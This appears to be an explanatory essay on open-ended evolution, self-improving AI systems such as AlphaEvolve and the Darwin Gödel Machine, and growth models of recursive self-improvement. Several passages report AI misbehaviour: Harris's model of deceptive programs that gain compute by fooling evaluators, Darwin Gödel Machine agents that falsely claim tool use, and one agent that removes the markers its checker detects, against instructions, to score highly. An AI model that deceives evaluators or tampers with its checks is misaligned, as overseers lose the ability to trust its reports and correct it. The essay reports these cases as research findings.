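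EQU compares two strings of 32 bits and outputs a 1 wherever they match and a 0 wherever they differ. The shortest program that the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions. They ran the experiment with three kinds of reward:

| Functions that earned extra speed | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| EQU and all eight simpler functions | 50 | 23 |
| EQU and six or seven of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 |
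| EQU alone | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the bottom row each tried about 21.5 million different programs, against 12.2 million in the top row, because their programs tended to stay short and reproduce quickly. But there are about 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible programs of the ancestor's length, and these populations got no reward for intermediate steps toward the few that perform EQU. The middle row shows that no single simpler function was essential. Lenski and colleagues left out each simpler function in turn, and each pair of them, and EQU still evolved in at least one of the ten populations under every arrangement.

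Programs seldom evolved EQU through steady improvement. In the population that the researchers traced most closely, EQU appeared at the 111th step from the ancestor, and 18 of those steps made the program worse. One of them destroyed its ability to perform NAND, a simple rewarded function, and cut its fitness by more than half. The next mutation produced EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful change, EQU disappeared, so a rule that discarded every inferior version would have blocked this route.

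Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had biased the experiment toward success by rewarding the simpler functions. They replied that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate stages, which is a fair answer for biology. But the objection still applies to the hope that survival alone will direct improvement, because people chose which functions to reward. People also wrote the first self-copying program in both Avida and Tierra, so reproduction did not have to evolve in either experiment.

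The populations that never evolved EQU still reproduced for as long as the experiment lasted. Their programs were small, their generations were quick, and nothing in their environment favored greater complexity. Lehman and Stanley (2008) observed in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* that selection may sometimes act against increasing complexity. An extra part takes time to copy and can be broken by mutation, so it lasts only if it gives an advantage in that environment. Survival therefore often favors small, simple organisms, and the environment determines whether they become more complex.

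### Searching without a target

If the environment has to direct evolution, an experimenter might simply reward progress towards the desired result. Avida gave no credit for partial progress towards EQU itself. In a maze, an experimenter can reward partial progress because a program can measure how far a robot is from the exit.

Lehman and Stanley evolved small neural networks to drive a simulated robot through such mazes. In the goal-directed version, the search kept and varied the networks whose robots finished closest to the goal. In a maze with a dead end just short of the goal, robots that entered the dead end scored well, while robots on the correct path scored badly because they first had to move away from the goal. The search usually filled up with networks that drove robots into the dead end. Lehman and Stanley (2011) write in *Abandoning Objectives* that an objective function can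 actively misdirect the search that is meant to reach it.

Their alternative, *novelty search*, uses the goal only to recognise when a robot has reached it. It rewards a network for bringing its robot somewhere that earlier robots did not go. Once robots have reached the dead end, going there again earns no reward, so the search moves on to the other passages. Novelty search solved the maze significantly more often than the goal-directed search.

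The result depends on the size of the search space. A walled maze contains a limited number of places, so a search that keeps finding new ones must eventually come near the exit. Among 10⁷⁰ programs, a search could produce new kinds of failure for as long as it ran. Novelty search has no target, but a designer still has to decide which differences count as new. In the maze, the designer used the robot's position, and that choice built information about what mattered into the search.

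A later system, POET, changes the challenges along with the solutions. Rui Wang, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley presented it in 2019. It trains a simulated two-legged walker on an obstacle course and works roughly as follows:

1. It starts with one easy course and one walker.
2. From time to time it makes altered copies of the existing courses, with wider gaps, taller stumps or rougher ground.
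3. It keeps a new course only if the present walkers find it neither trivial nor hopeless, and it prefers courses unlike those it has already seen.
4. It goes on training a walker on each course, and it moves a walker to a different course if it does better there than the current one.

The last step often mattered. One walker on flat ground had settled into a shuffle on one knee, which worked well enough that training never improved on it. Its descendant on a course with stumps had to stand up to get over them, and was faster than the original when it returned to the flat course. POET also produced walkers for courses so difficult that training a walker directly on them failed. As in Avida, success depended on stepping stones, but POET generates them itself. People still supplied the kinds of obstacle and the score for walking, so POET could create new courses but could not change what the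 walkers were scored on.

### What counts as open-ended

Ray and his critics disagreed about whether Tierra was open-ended partly because they had no agreed test. Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed one in 2024. They define open-endedness relative to an observer who watches a system produce a series of things, which they call artefacts, and who tries to predict the later ones from the earlier ones. A system is open-ended for that observer if its artefacts are both novel and learnable:

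- They are *novel* if the observer's predictions get worse further ahead. Whatever the observer has seen so far, and whichever future artefact we pick, there is a later one that the observer would predict less well.
- They are *learnable* if a longer history helps. For any given future artefact, the observer predicts it better after seeing more of the artefacts that come before it.

An observer who has understood a clock is never surprised by it again, so a clock fails the novelty condition. Random digits fail the learnability condition, because seeing a million of them doesn't help an observer predict the next one. Tierra's early arms race plausibly satisfies both conditions. Somebody who had seen only the ancestor would not have predicted hyper-parasites, and would have found them easier to understand after seeing parasites. The long periods in which the programs hardly changed are harder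 to fit to the definition, and an observer who has grasped POET's few kinds of obstacle must eventually stop being surprised by it.

A system could meet the definition by continuing to produce novel, learnable things, even if nobody wanted them and the rate of production was constant or falling. An intelligence explosion also requires acceleration.

### Evolution when programs design their successors

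In Tierra and Avida, variation came from random copying errors, whereas an AI that designs its successor makes large, directed changes. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) adapts evolutionary theory to that case. Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, begins with a result about ordinary natural selection that the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1930. In a population without mutation, mean fitness rises in each generation by the variance of fitness divided by its mean. Suppose half a population has fitness 1 and half has fitness 3. The mean is 2 and the variance is 1, so mean fitness rises by 0.5, to 2.5, in the next generation. It rises because the fitter type now makes up three quarters of the population.

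Mutation adds a second term to the sum, usually a negative one. A type that makes four copies of itself, of which 70% are defective, leaves 1.2 sound ones, while a type that makes two, of which 10% are defective, leaves 1.8. Selection can therefore favour the second type, although its basic fitness is half as great. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", and experiments with viruses have confirmed it.

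Harris replaces random mutation with a branching tree:

1. Each point on the tree is a program. Arrows lead from it to the successors it might design, each with a probability.
2. People decide how much computing power to allocate to each program's descendants. This allocation is the fitness function.
3. Programs with a larger allocation have more descendants, which design successors of their own. The process only moves forward, and no earlier program ever comes back.

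People can refuse to run a design but cannot choose which designs a given program will suggest.

Fitness does not necessarily rise in this set-up, and it can fall to zero if each program designs a single successor that is a little worse than itself. A program's long-run success depends on its *lineage exponent*, the average factor by which its line of descendants grows per generation (a geometric mean, because growth multiplies). Over enough generations, a program's ability to design successors therefore matters more than its own fitness. Suppose program A has fitness 3 but all its descendants have fitness 1.5, while program B has fitness 1 and all its descendants have fitness 2. After one generation, A's line is three times the size of B's. After five, B's line is ahead by 16 to about 15.2, and its lead keeps growing.

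Harris proves results under two further conditions. The weaker one is that each program has at least a fixed probability, η, of producing a successor no less fit than itself. The long-run average fitness then cannot fall below η times the highest fitness the tree can reach, but fitness can still rise and fall forever. If η is 0.1 and the highest reachable fitness is 10, the average is only guaranteed to be at least 1.

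The stronger condition is *η-locking*. With probability at least η, each program produces a locked copy of itself, which can only make further copies. If reachable fitness also has an upper limit, the mean fitness of the population must approach that limit. Locked copies of a program with fitness 9 multiply ninefold in every generation. A rival line with fitness 8 that starts at the same size is about 360 times smaller after 50 generations. The population therefore never loses its best design so far, and a better design displaces it when one appears. Self-improving programs such as the Darwin Gödel Machine take a milder form of the same precaution by keeping an archive of earlier versions.

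Under these conditions, the locked copies end up as almost the whole population, so nearly every program has stopped designing. The theorem describes improvement that levels off at a ceiling. Without the ceiling, mean fitness still reaches ever higher values, but a large share of the population may be useless. In one of Harris's examples, each new champion is so much fitter than everything before it that its offspring dominate the next generation. If a tenth of those offspring are locked copies, another tenth are the next champion and the rest do not work, nearly 80% of the population consists of failures while the mean goes to infinity. Harris does not know whether the mean could also keep dropping back to low values.

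High fitness is good for people only if the allocation rewards what they need. A high average doesn't make people safe if one program of zero fitness could cause a catastrophe. When people judge the programs themselves, programs may also gain fitness by deceiving them. Harris considers a case in which fitness is the sum of a part from real capability and a part from deception. He assumes that the two vary independently, so that a deceptive program is neither better nor worse at designing capable successors. With η-locking and limited fitness, total fitness approaches its maximum, which requires both parts to approach theirs.

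Suppose capability can add up to 10 points to a program's fitness and deception up to 3. A fully capable honest program then has a fitness of 10, and an equally capable program that is also fully deceptive has 13. If the two lines start with equal numbers and pass on their traits unchanged, the deceptive line is about 14 times larger than the honest one after ten generations. Survival here is a selection effect driven by the evaluators' own allocations, and it doesn't require any program to want to deceive anyone.

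The result depends on deception increasing fitness on balance. If evaluators caught deception often enough and withdrew computing power when they did, it would lower fitness and selection would work against it. Selection would still favour any deception they failed to catch. The model also omits much of real AI development. Its programs do not communicate, respond to what people do, or combine code from separate lines, whereas AI companies constantly borrow from one another's work.

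Harris provisionally advises basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, rather than on human judgment. He accepts that this would remove only the selection for fooling human evaluators and would leave reward hacking in place. The storage space in the forum proposal is also an objective criterion, yet it selects for something nobody should want. Harris's model assumes that people control the computing power, so it stops applying once a program takes over storage for itself and begins to set its own fitness.

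## Self-improving programs and the scores that steer them

Harris's advice to select programs by their performance on a well-defined computing task is close to what engineers already do. In most of the self-improving programs of 2025 and 2026, a language model proposes a change to some code, another program scores the result, and the changes that score well become the starting point for further changes. How much such a program can improve depends on which parts of itself it can change and how well the score reflects what its designers want.

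### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve is a system for finding better algorithms, built at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain that the user supplies two things. One is a working program, which can be very crude, with marks around the parts that the system may change. The other is a function that takes a candidate program and returns one or more numbers, where higher is better. The loop then runs as follows:

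1. A sampler picks a parent program from a database of earlier attempts, adds a few others for inspiration, and puts them all into a prompt with their scores.
2. A language model writes an edit to the parent. The first version used two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash for speed and Gemini 2.0 Pro for quality.
3. The system applies the edit and runs the user's function on the new program. Easy tests can come first, so that only promising candidates reach the expensive ones.
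4. The new program enters the database with its score. The database favours high scores but keeps a variety of programs, so that the search does not settle too early on one approach.

The language model produces the variation that came from copying errors in Tierra and Avida, and its edits are far better than random ones. Avida's populations tried millions of programs, whereas AlphaEvolve needs only a few thousand. Selection matters too, because the results were clearly worse when Novikov and colleagues had the model improve the same starting program repeatedly instead of building on earlier successes. They were also worse when a single small language model did all the writing. So improving Gemini improves AlphaEvolve, which is one of the links a self-improving loop needs.

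Novikov and colleagues tried the system on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. Its most famous result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the previous method, based on an algorithm from 1969, needed 49. For 3 × 3 matrices it needed 23, which equalled a record from 1976. Many of the answers it matched probably cannot be improved.

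*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a later paper on this work, calls the evaluator a "fitness function", and the user typically provides it. Writing one can be quick. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the team set up most of the mathematical experiments within hours. But a good evaluator can take much longer. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts work with AlphaEvolve, describes users who spent many months working out the constraints and rewards that would guide it to valid solutions. They often learned what they should have asked for only by seeing what the system produced.

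### From a faster kernel to a shorter training run

Google has also used AlphaEvolve on the software that trains Gemini, the family of models AlphaEvolve runs on. One target was a *kernel*, a small, heavily tuned program that performs a single operation on a chip. This kernel multiplies large matrices by cutting them into tiles. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and details of the chip, and engineers had written rules for choosing it.

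Novikov and colleagues collected matrix shapes from real use, had AlphaEvolve evolve a new rule on half of them, and tested it on the other half. The rule only decided how the kernel cut up the matrices, so a bad rule could slow the kernel but not make its results wrong. Each rule's score was the kernel's running time on real chips. The winning rule made the kernel 23% faster on average, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1%.

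The gain shrank because the kernel accounted for only a small part of the training time. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes about 81% as long, a saving of 19%. If that saves one day of a 100-day training run, the kernel must originally have taken a little over five days. Even an infinitely fast kernel would save only those five days. Yet Alexander Novikov told the magazine VentureBeat, for *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*, that the team looked for critical pieces of the system where a speed-up would have as much impact as possible.

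Cutting training time by 1% does little to speed up the next round. Novikov and colleagues call the gains so far "moderate" and say the feedback loop for improving the next AlphaEvolve takes months. If each round took three months and saved another 1%, Google would need 69 rounds, or more than 17 years, to halve its training time.

This calculation understates what AlphaEvolve could contribute, because engineers can work on many kernels at once. If every part of a training run became 23% faster, so would the whole run. The system also sped up a kernel for attention, the central operation in language models, by 32% in a model that was already in use. The time and computing needed to check each candidate are a harder limit. A computer can time a kernel almost at once, but finding out whether a different mix of training data produces a better model requires training a model. AlphaEvolve can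 use roughly 100 hours of computing to test each candidate. That is enough to train a small model, whose result may carry over to a large one, but nobody can run thousands of full training runs to compare their scores.

The saving in labour was much larger than the saving in computing power. Tuning the kernel took days of automated experiments. The same work would have taken engineers several months according to Novikov and colleagues, or weeks according to the announcement.

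A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the company's AI chips. The system had also found better rules for managing cached data in two days, a job that used to take months, and had cut surplus writes by Google's Spanner database by 20%. The post gives no new figure for Gemini's training time and doesn't quantify the gain from the chip designs. The missing chip figure matters because other design software had independently caught the one chip saving that Novikov and colleagues reported in 2025.

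According to the same post, AlphaEvolve doubled the training speed of a large model at Klarna, a payments company. If that is right, Google's 1% gain may be small partly because its engineers had already tuned their software thoroughly. A company with less efficient code has more to gain, but it can remove the same inefficiency only once.

Google put AlphaEvolve on general sale in July 2026. According to Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, customers still have to supply a starting program and an evaluator. The retailer Coolblue, for example, scored demand forecasts over one week and four weeks, and added a penalty for forecasts that were too low because it wanted to avoid running out of stock. AlphaEvolve could not have discovered that preference from the sales data. A director at the software company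 JetBrains told Google that engineers "still own the benchmark, review, and release decision".

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve improves whatever program its user gives it, which is rarely part of AlphaEvolve itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine instead rewrites its own code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) intended it as a practical version of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine that uses tests in place of proofs.

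The system consists of coding agents. Each one is a language model surrounded by ordinary code, called *scaffolding*, which contains its instructions, its tools and its way of working through a task. The agents can rewrite the scaffolding but not the language model, which stayed frozen throughout. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. Each round had four steps:

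1. The system picked a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Agents with high scores and few offspring had the best chance, but every agent had some chance.
2. The parent examined the logs of its own test results, proposed one new feature and wrote it into a copy of its code.
3. The new agent took a test of 10 coding tasks. If it did well enough, it went on to more.
4. If the new agent could still edit code, it joined the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent. The system discarded the rest.

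Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of problems from real Python projects, and Polyglot covers several programming languages. They also tested the winning agents on the other benchmark and with other language models.

| Test | First agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, the 50 tasks that guided the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
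| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Agent evolved on SWE-bench, tested on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Agent evolved on Polyglot, tested on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Agent evolved on SWE-bench, with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

An agent picked for scoring best on 50 tasks is probably good, but it probably also got lucky on those tasks. In the two Polyglot rows, the winner's lead over the first agent fell from 24 points on 50 tasks to 16.5 on the full benchmark. The SWE-bench winner achieved most of that 16.5-point gain when tested on Polyglot, while the Polyglot winner showed a much smaller gain on SWE-bench.

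The changes were modest. The agents learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, to replace a single passage of text, and to try a task several times and use another call to the model to choose the best attempt. Human engineers use the same techniques, and the best agent performed about as well as the best open-source agent designed by people, but worse than the best commercial ones. A better language model then added 9.5 points to the best agent's score without further self-modification, so the old model had been limiting it. The better model did not help the first agent, which was limited by its scaffolding.

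The most useful evidence on whether improvement feeds on itself is Zhang and colleagues' comparison of the full system with a version in which the original agent, rather than its improved successors, made all the changes. That version improved at first, but its gains soon tapered off, while the full system kept improving. This is direct evidence that agents that had become better at coding were also better at rewriting agents. The comparison covers only 80 rounds, which took about two weeks on SWE-bench, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have continued to improve.

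They also tried removing the archive, so that each agent built on the latest one. That version fell behind because one bad change made every later improvement harder. In the full run, the winner's ancestors included two agents that scored worse than their parents, much as the evolution of EQU in Avida involved harmful mutations.

SWE-bench Verified has since lost much of its standing. OpenAI audited the benchmark in February 2026 and found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and in at least 59.4% of them the tests rejected correct solutions. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, later rated the benchmark "Flawed" in its *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026).

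These faults make a score of 50% hard to interpret as a measure of ability. They matter less when comparing the first agent with the last, because both used the same model and faced the same faulty tests. Better scaffolding might have helped the model reproduce a solution it remembered, but the transfer to Polyglot is evidence that this doesn't explain the whole improvement. Zhang and colleagues chose Polyglot partly because models were less likely to have trained on it.

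### When the program changes the score

A faulty score misleads the people who read it, and inside a self-improvement loop it also determines what the loop produces next. In a side experiment by Zhang and colleagues, agents sometimes claimed to have used a tool, such as one that runs tests, when they had not. The researchers had the system try to fix this and scored it with a program that looked for special markers in the logs. Some agents then reported their tool use more accurately, but one removed the markers, although the researchers had told it not to, and got a high score because the scoring program had nothing to detect.

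This is a clear case of reward hacking. The agent could edit the code that contained the markers, and removing them raised the score. The archive at least lets researchers trace such a change to the agent that made it. Zhang and colleagues suggest keeping one part of the system unmodifiable so that it can evaluate and, if necessary, stop the rest.

Putting the evaluator out of a system's reach does not help if the system generates its own evaluations. Its score can then rise because it has become more consistent with itself. Chen and colleagues describe two cases in their survey. Models that write both a program and its tests tend to make the same mistake in each, so the wrong program passes. Models that answer questions about pictures can train themselves by rewarding answers that agree with one another, and a study of such models found that agreement could rise while the models made less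 use of the picture.

### Later systems

Several later designs let the program change more of the loop. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine beyond coding. The original design relied on the fact that rewriting an agent is itself a coding task, so an agent that codes better should also rewrite itself better. An agent that became better at chemistry would not have this advantage. Hyperagents therefore combine a part that does the task with a part that writes the next version, and they can edit both. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits systems of this kind with gains in several domains and calls them fully open-ended.

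The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) covers two other systems. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while working on a software problem. The Huxley-Gödel Machine changes the rule for choosing parents by judging each agent on how productive its whole line of descendants is likely to be. Chen and colleagues add the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the evaluators evolve along with the agents.

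| System | What it can rewrite | How it decides which versions to build on |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its scaffolding | The agent's own test score, and how few offspring it has |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Its scaffolding | The estimated success of the agent's descendants |
| Hyperagents | Its scaffolding and the part that writes new versions | Results on the given task, with an archive |
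| Red Queen Gödel Machine | Its agents and their evaluators | Scores from evaluators that change over time |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine's rule is a practical analogue of Harris's lineage exponent, because it can favour an agent with a mediocre score whose descendants do well.

The Red Queen design addresses a different weakness, which is that a fixed test stops being informative once the agents pass nearly all of it. A system meant to keep improving will eventually need a harder test. But evaluators that can change can also get worse, for instance by favouring whatever the agents already do well. The design therefore evolves the evaluators and agents together within limited periods, or epochs, to keep the scores from shifting too freely.

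### How fast self-improvement would be with a perfect score

A program's test score is only a stand-in for how good it is at producing better programs. Wang (2018), in *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency*, asked how quickly a system would improve if its score measured that ability perfectly.

His model has a finite set of programs, one of which is the best. Each program produces another at random, according to its own fixed probabilities. The system runs its current program, switches to the new one if it has a better score, and otherwise tries again. A program's ideal score is the average number of steps needed to reach the best program from it, so lower is better.

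Wang illustrates this with four programs. Call them A, B, C and D, where A is the best:

- B produces A three times out of four, so it needs 4/3 steps on average.
- C produces each of the four with equal probability. If it had to wait for A it would need 4 steps, but B is a useful intermediate, and by accepting B as well it needs only 8/3.
- D never produces A. It produces B 58% of the time, so it needs about 1.7 steps to reach B and another 4/3 from there, or about 3.1 in all.

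He computed the scores by starting from A and adding the next-closest program each time, the way route-planning software finds shortest paths. He simulated sets of up to 2²⁰ programs, or about a million. The starting program chose at random, and on its own would have needed about a million tries to find the best program in the largest set. With the ideal score, the number of steps grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of programs, so each doubling of the set added about the same few steps.

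That would be very fast self-improvement, but the speed comes almost entirely from the score, which Wang computed in advance from complete knowledge of what every program could produce. He points out that computing it takes longer than checking every program to find the best. The result therefore assumes that somebody has already solved a harder problem than the one the system is solving.

The simulation also made the best program easier to reach. Each program could produce between 10 and 100 others, drawn at random from the whole set, so a short chain of intermediates led from almost anywhere to the best one. Real programs are not guaranteed to be connected this way. When Avida rewarded only EQU, none of 50 populations found it. Wang's set of programs is also finite, so the process stops when it reaches the best one.

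As a practical substitute, Wang suggested scoring each program on design tasks whose results a computer can check. The Darwin Gödel Machine does roughly this. Wang left open how such a system behaves when its score is noisy or biased, as every practical score is.

### Whether a system has to understand itself

Some researchers think self-improving programs lack self-knowledge rather than a better score. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) starts from an idea of the mathematician John von Neumann, who observed in the 1940s that machines generally build things simpler than themselves, while living things can have descendants more complex than they are. He proposed a critical level of complexity below which each generation is simpler than the last and above which each can be at least as complex as its parent.

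The 2026 paper proposes a similar threshold for self-improvement. The condition for crossing it is *introspection*, meaning that a system can simulate its own operation and use the simulation to choose what to change. The mathematics relies on a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene, which implies that a program can obtain and work with a complete copy of its own code. Such a program could run the copy inside a simulated computer, alter it and compare the results. The three authors use this construction to prove, among other results, that no general method can decide whether a given change is an improvement.

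They judge that present language models have only "quasi-introspection". A model can sometimes report on its own confidence, but it cannot access most of its own parameters or rewrite them at will. They connect this with the way many self-improvement loops level off. A model that revises its own answers without outside feedback usually stops improving after a few rounds, and sometimes makes its answers worse.

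The theorem proves that introspective programs can exist. It does not show that language models fall short of the threshold or that they need to reach it, and the authors accept that their verdict on current models is a judgment about architecture. They have no way to measure a model's complexity, so nobody can tell how close a system is to the threshold. Their condition applies to a system that improves itself completely and on its own. AlphaEvolve shortened Gemini's training without a description of Gemini's parameters, because timing a kernel does not require one. The undecidability result does not prevent this, since a test can settle whether a particular kernel runs faster even though no method settles every case.

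If levelling off comes from a lack of outside feedback, supplying feedback should help whether or not the system can introspect. The evidence from code fits this simpler explanation better.

### Where improvement has been reliable

Chen and colleagues sort the papers in their survey by two questions. The first is what the system improves:

| What improves | Papers |
|---|---|
| Its behaviour in use, including its scaffolding | 393 |
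| The model, through further training | 340 |
| The evaluator | 318 |
| The research process itself | 139 |
| None of these (theory, limits and safety) | 60 |

The second question is who checks the improvement. A person may review each change, a program may score the changes while people audit the results, or the system may approve its own changes with no human review. Nearly all the papers describe systems of the second kind. The rarest and most consequential kind of system would approve its own changes and also rewrite its definition of "better".

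They also rank the possible sources of a score. Formal proof checkers, which cannot accept a wrong proof, are at the top, and a model's unaided opinion of its own work is at the bottom. Improvement has been strongest where the score comes from near the top, as in mathematical proof and code, because proof checkers and software tests give a clear pass or fail. In one test that the survey reports, guides written by people raised agents' success rate by 16.2 points, while guides written by language models produced no measurable gain. A language model can easily write a guide, but judging its quality is harder to automate.

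The survey warrants some caution because it covers only a sample of recent papers, 74% of them from 2026, and one person classified them. Many of the results are too new for anyone else to have repeated them. AI companies also do the most advanced work, and outsiders can see only what the companies choose to publish.

The largest gap that Chen and colleagues identify is that few researchers study how to measure self-improvement well enough for regulators or companies to base decisions on the results. Most experiments report how good the final system is at some task. To find out whether improvement compounds, researchers would need to measure how good each version is at producing the next one, and how much computing power that takes. The Darwin Gödel Machine experiment made a start by comparing agents that could improve their improvers with agents that could not.

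### Who sets the objective

People chose what all these systems would improve, including the kernel, the benchmark and the mathematics problems. Even the Red Queen machine's evaluators change within a search that its designers set up. None of the systems has chosen its own objective, partly because the researchers wanted results they could check, so this is weak evidence that a system could not choose one.

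Jeff Clune, one of the researchers behind both POET and the Darwin Gödel Machine, has spent much of his career on algorithms that might get past this limit. He writes in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* that open-ended algorithms are creative, can surprise their makers and "produce endless discovery". He has co-founded the company Recursive Superintelligence to develop self-improving AI. He thinks that somebody will build such AI in any case, that it could cure diseases and create abundance, and that people who worry about its safety should therefore help build it.

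The essay does not claim that these systems will choose their own objectives. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper comes closer, proposing to let the tasks evolve along with the agents, as POET's obstacle courses evolved along with its walkers. The system would then no longer depend on a single benchmark. When its agents had mastered one kind of problem, it would generate another, and it could do so indefinitely.

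Something would still have to decide which new problems are worth solving, because a computer can generate endless problems that nobody cares about. Some researchers already use language models for this, asking them to predict what people would find interesting. The standard still comes from people, but no person has to apply it to each task. The model's predictions could be hacked like any other score, so a system that generates its own problems might drift towards ones that only look interesting to the model.

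Clune also sees a use in safety for open-ended search. He and others at his company have built systems that look for surprising abilities and failures in AI models, so that developers can correct them. Unlike a fixed benchmark, these systems can find failures that nobody had thought to test for. But they still need a way to recognise a failure, and harmful behaviour is harder to score than a kernel's speed.

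## Growth models: when a feedback loop accelerates and when it fades

Nobody knows whether the Darwin Gödel Machine would have kept improving after its 80 rounds. Economists use growth models to study the same question for AI research as a whole. In these models, better AI does more research, but research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out.

### The basic equation

In their 2025 paper for Forethought, Eth and Davidson use a toy model to illustrate when the feedback loop accelerates and when it fades. AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and each system writes one paper a month. The papers reduce the computing power each system needs, so the same chips can run more systems.

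Suppose an AI system writes one paper a month, and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers. After two months, the same chips can run two systems. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two systems need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four systems need four and a half. Progress slows because the work triples each time while the number of systems only doubles. Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers, and the work keeps growing by half each time. Two systems finish the second doubling in a month and a half, and each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would take eight months in total.

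The general version needs two quantities. *S* is the efficiency of AI software, or how much research AI can do on a given stock of chips. *E* is all the effort that has ever gone into improving that software. The model makes two assumptions:

1. Efficiency grows as a power of cumulative effort, S = E^r. Each doubling of *E* therefore doubles *S* *r* times.
2. AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, so effort per year is proportional to *S*.

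The first assumption means that E = S^(1/r). Each doubling of *S* multiplies cumulative effort by 2^(1/r), so each doubling requires 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. The workforce is twice as large as it was at the same stage of the previous doubling, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r)/2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

The table works this out for three values of *r*, with a first doubling that takes six months.

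| | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort for each doubling, relative to the last | 4 times | 2 times | 1.41 times |
| Length of each doubling, relative to the last | 2 times | the same | 0.71 times |
| First four doublings, in months | 6, 12, 24, 48 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 |
| Time for ten doublings (a gain of about 1,000 times) | 511 years | 5 years | 20 months |

With *r* at 0.5, efficiency rises by the same amount every six months. With *r* at 1, it grows exponentially. With *r* at 2, the first doubling takes six months and all the later ones together take about 14.5, so the series ends after about 20.5 months. At that point the equation gives an infinite value, so it must stop describing real software some time before then.

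A loop that fades can still be fast at first. Eth and Davidson estimate that AI software now doubles in efficiency about every six months. They guess that the doubling time might drop to a month or two once AI can do all the research, because a company could use the chips that trained a model to run a huge number of copies of it. Starting from one month with *r* at 0.7, the first five doublings would take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Efficiency would rise about 30-fold in under a year, perhaps similar to recent yearly progress from better software and more chips combined. With *r* at 3 and the same start, the second doubling would take 19 days and the third 12.

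Researchers working at the same time also duplicate some of one another's work. The economist Charles Jones allowed for this in the 1995 growth model behind much of this literature. Suppose doubling the workforce makes progress only 1.5 times as fast, but *r*, the long-run ratio of growth in efficiency to growth in effort, is still 2. Each doubling then takes about 0.82 times as long as the last, and the series takes 33 months instead of 20.5. Duplication weakens the acceleration, but the threshold between speeding up and fading is still *r* = 1.

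### Estimates of *r*

The simplest way to estimate *r* is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. One study of many kinds of algorithm found a median improvement of 28% a year on problems with large datasets. Over roughly the same decades, the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, which suggests an *r* of about 4. Eth and Davidson advise treating that estimate with especially great caution. The other estimates they collected come from Epoch AI, which fitted more careful models to particular fields.

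| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (training data needed) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Of the fields Epoch studied, Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant to leading AI systems. The estimate for image recognition is uncertain, ranging from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's preliminary work suggested that the value for language models was at least as high.

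Eth and Davidson then raise their estimate of *r*. Better scaffolding and fine-tuning multiply the gains from better training, which might raise *r* by up to a factor of two. New abilities, which efficiency figures largely miss, might raise it by another factor of two. Their best guess is between 1 and 4. But all the data come from years when researchers' computing power was growing, so some of the progress may be due to the extra chips. For a world with a fixed stock of chips, they lower the range to between 0.5 and 2.

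Those are the outer columns of the first table. At one end of the range efficiency rises in a straight line, and at the other it explodes within two years. The data are not enough to settle the question, and the adjustments on both sides are informed guesses. Researcher counts also don't account for skill. Epoch's image figures measure how efficiently a system can be trained, whereas the basic equation depends on how efficiently it runs.

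*r* will not stay constant either, because it must fall to zero as software approaches the best that a given chip can do. The explosion would end when *r* dropped below 1. Eth and Davidson see no reason for that software limit to lie just above human ability. They expect training the first AI that can do all AI research to take far more computation than a human brain uses while growing up, which would leave plenty of room for improvement.

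### Computing power as a second input

In the basic equation, chips are used only to run AI researchers. But human and AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs, and the rest for experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model.

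If AI makes thinking abundant but the number of experiments stays fixed, the effect on research depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists call this the *elasticity of substitution*. If it is zero, every idea needs its own experiment, so extra ideas are useless. If it is high, a good enough theorist can work out most results without running experiments. The table shows how much research output rises under four assumptions, if thinking and experiments matter equally at the start.

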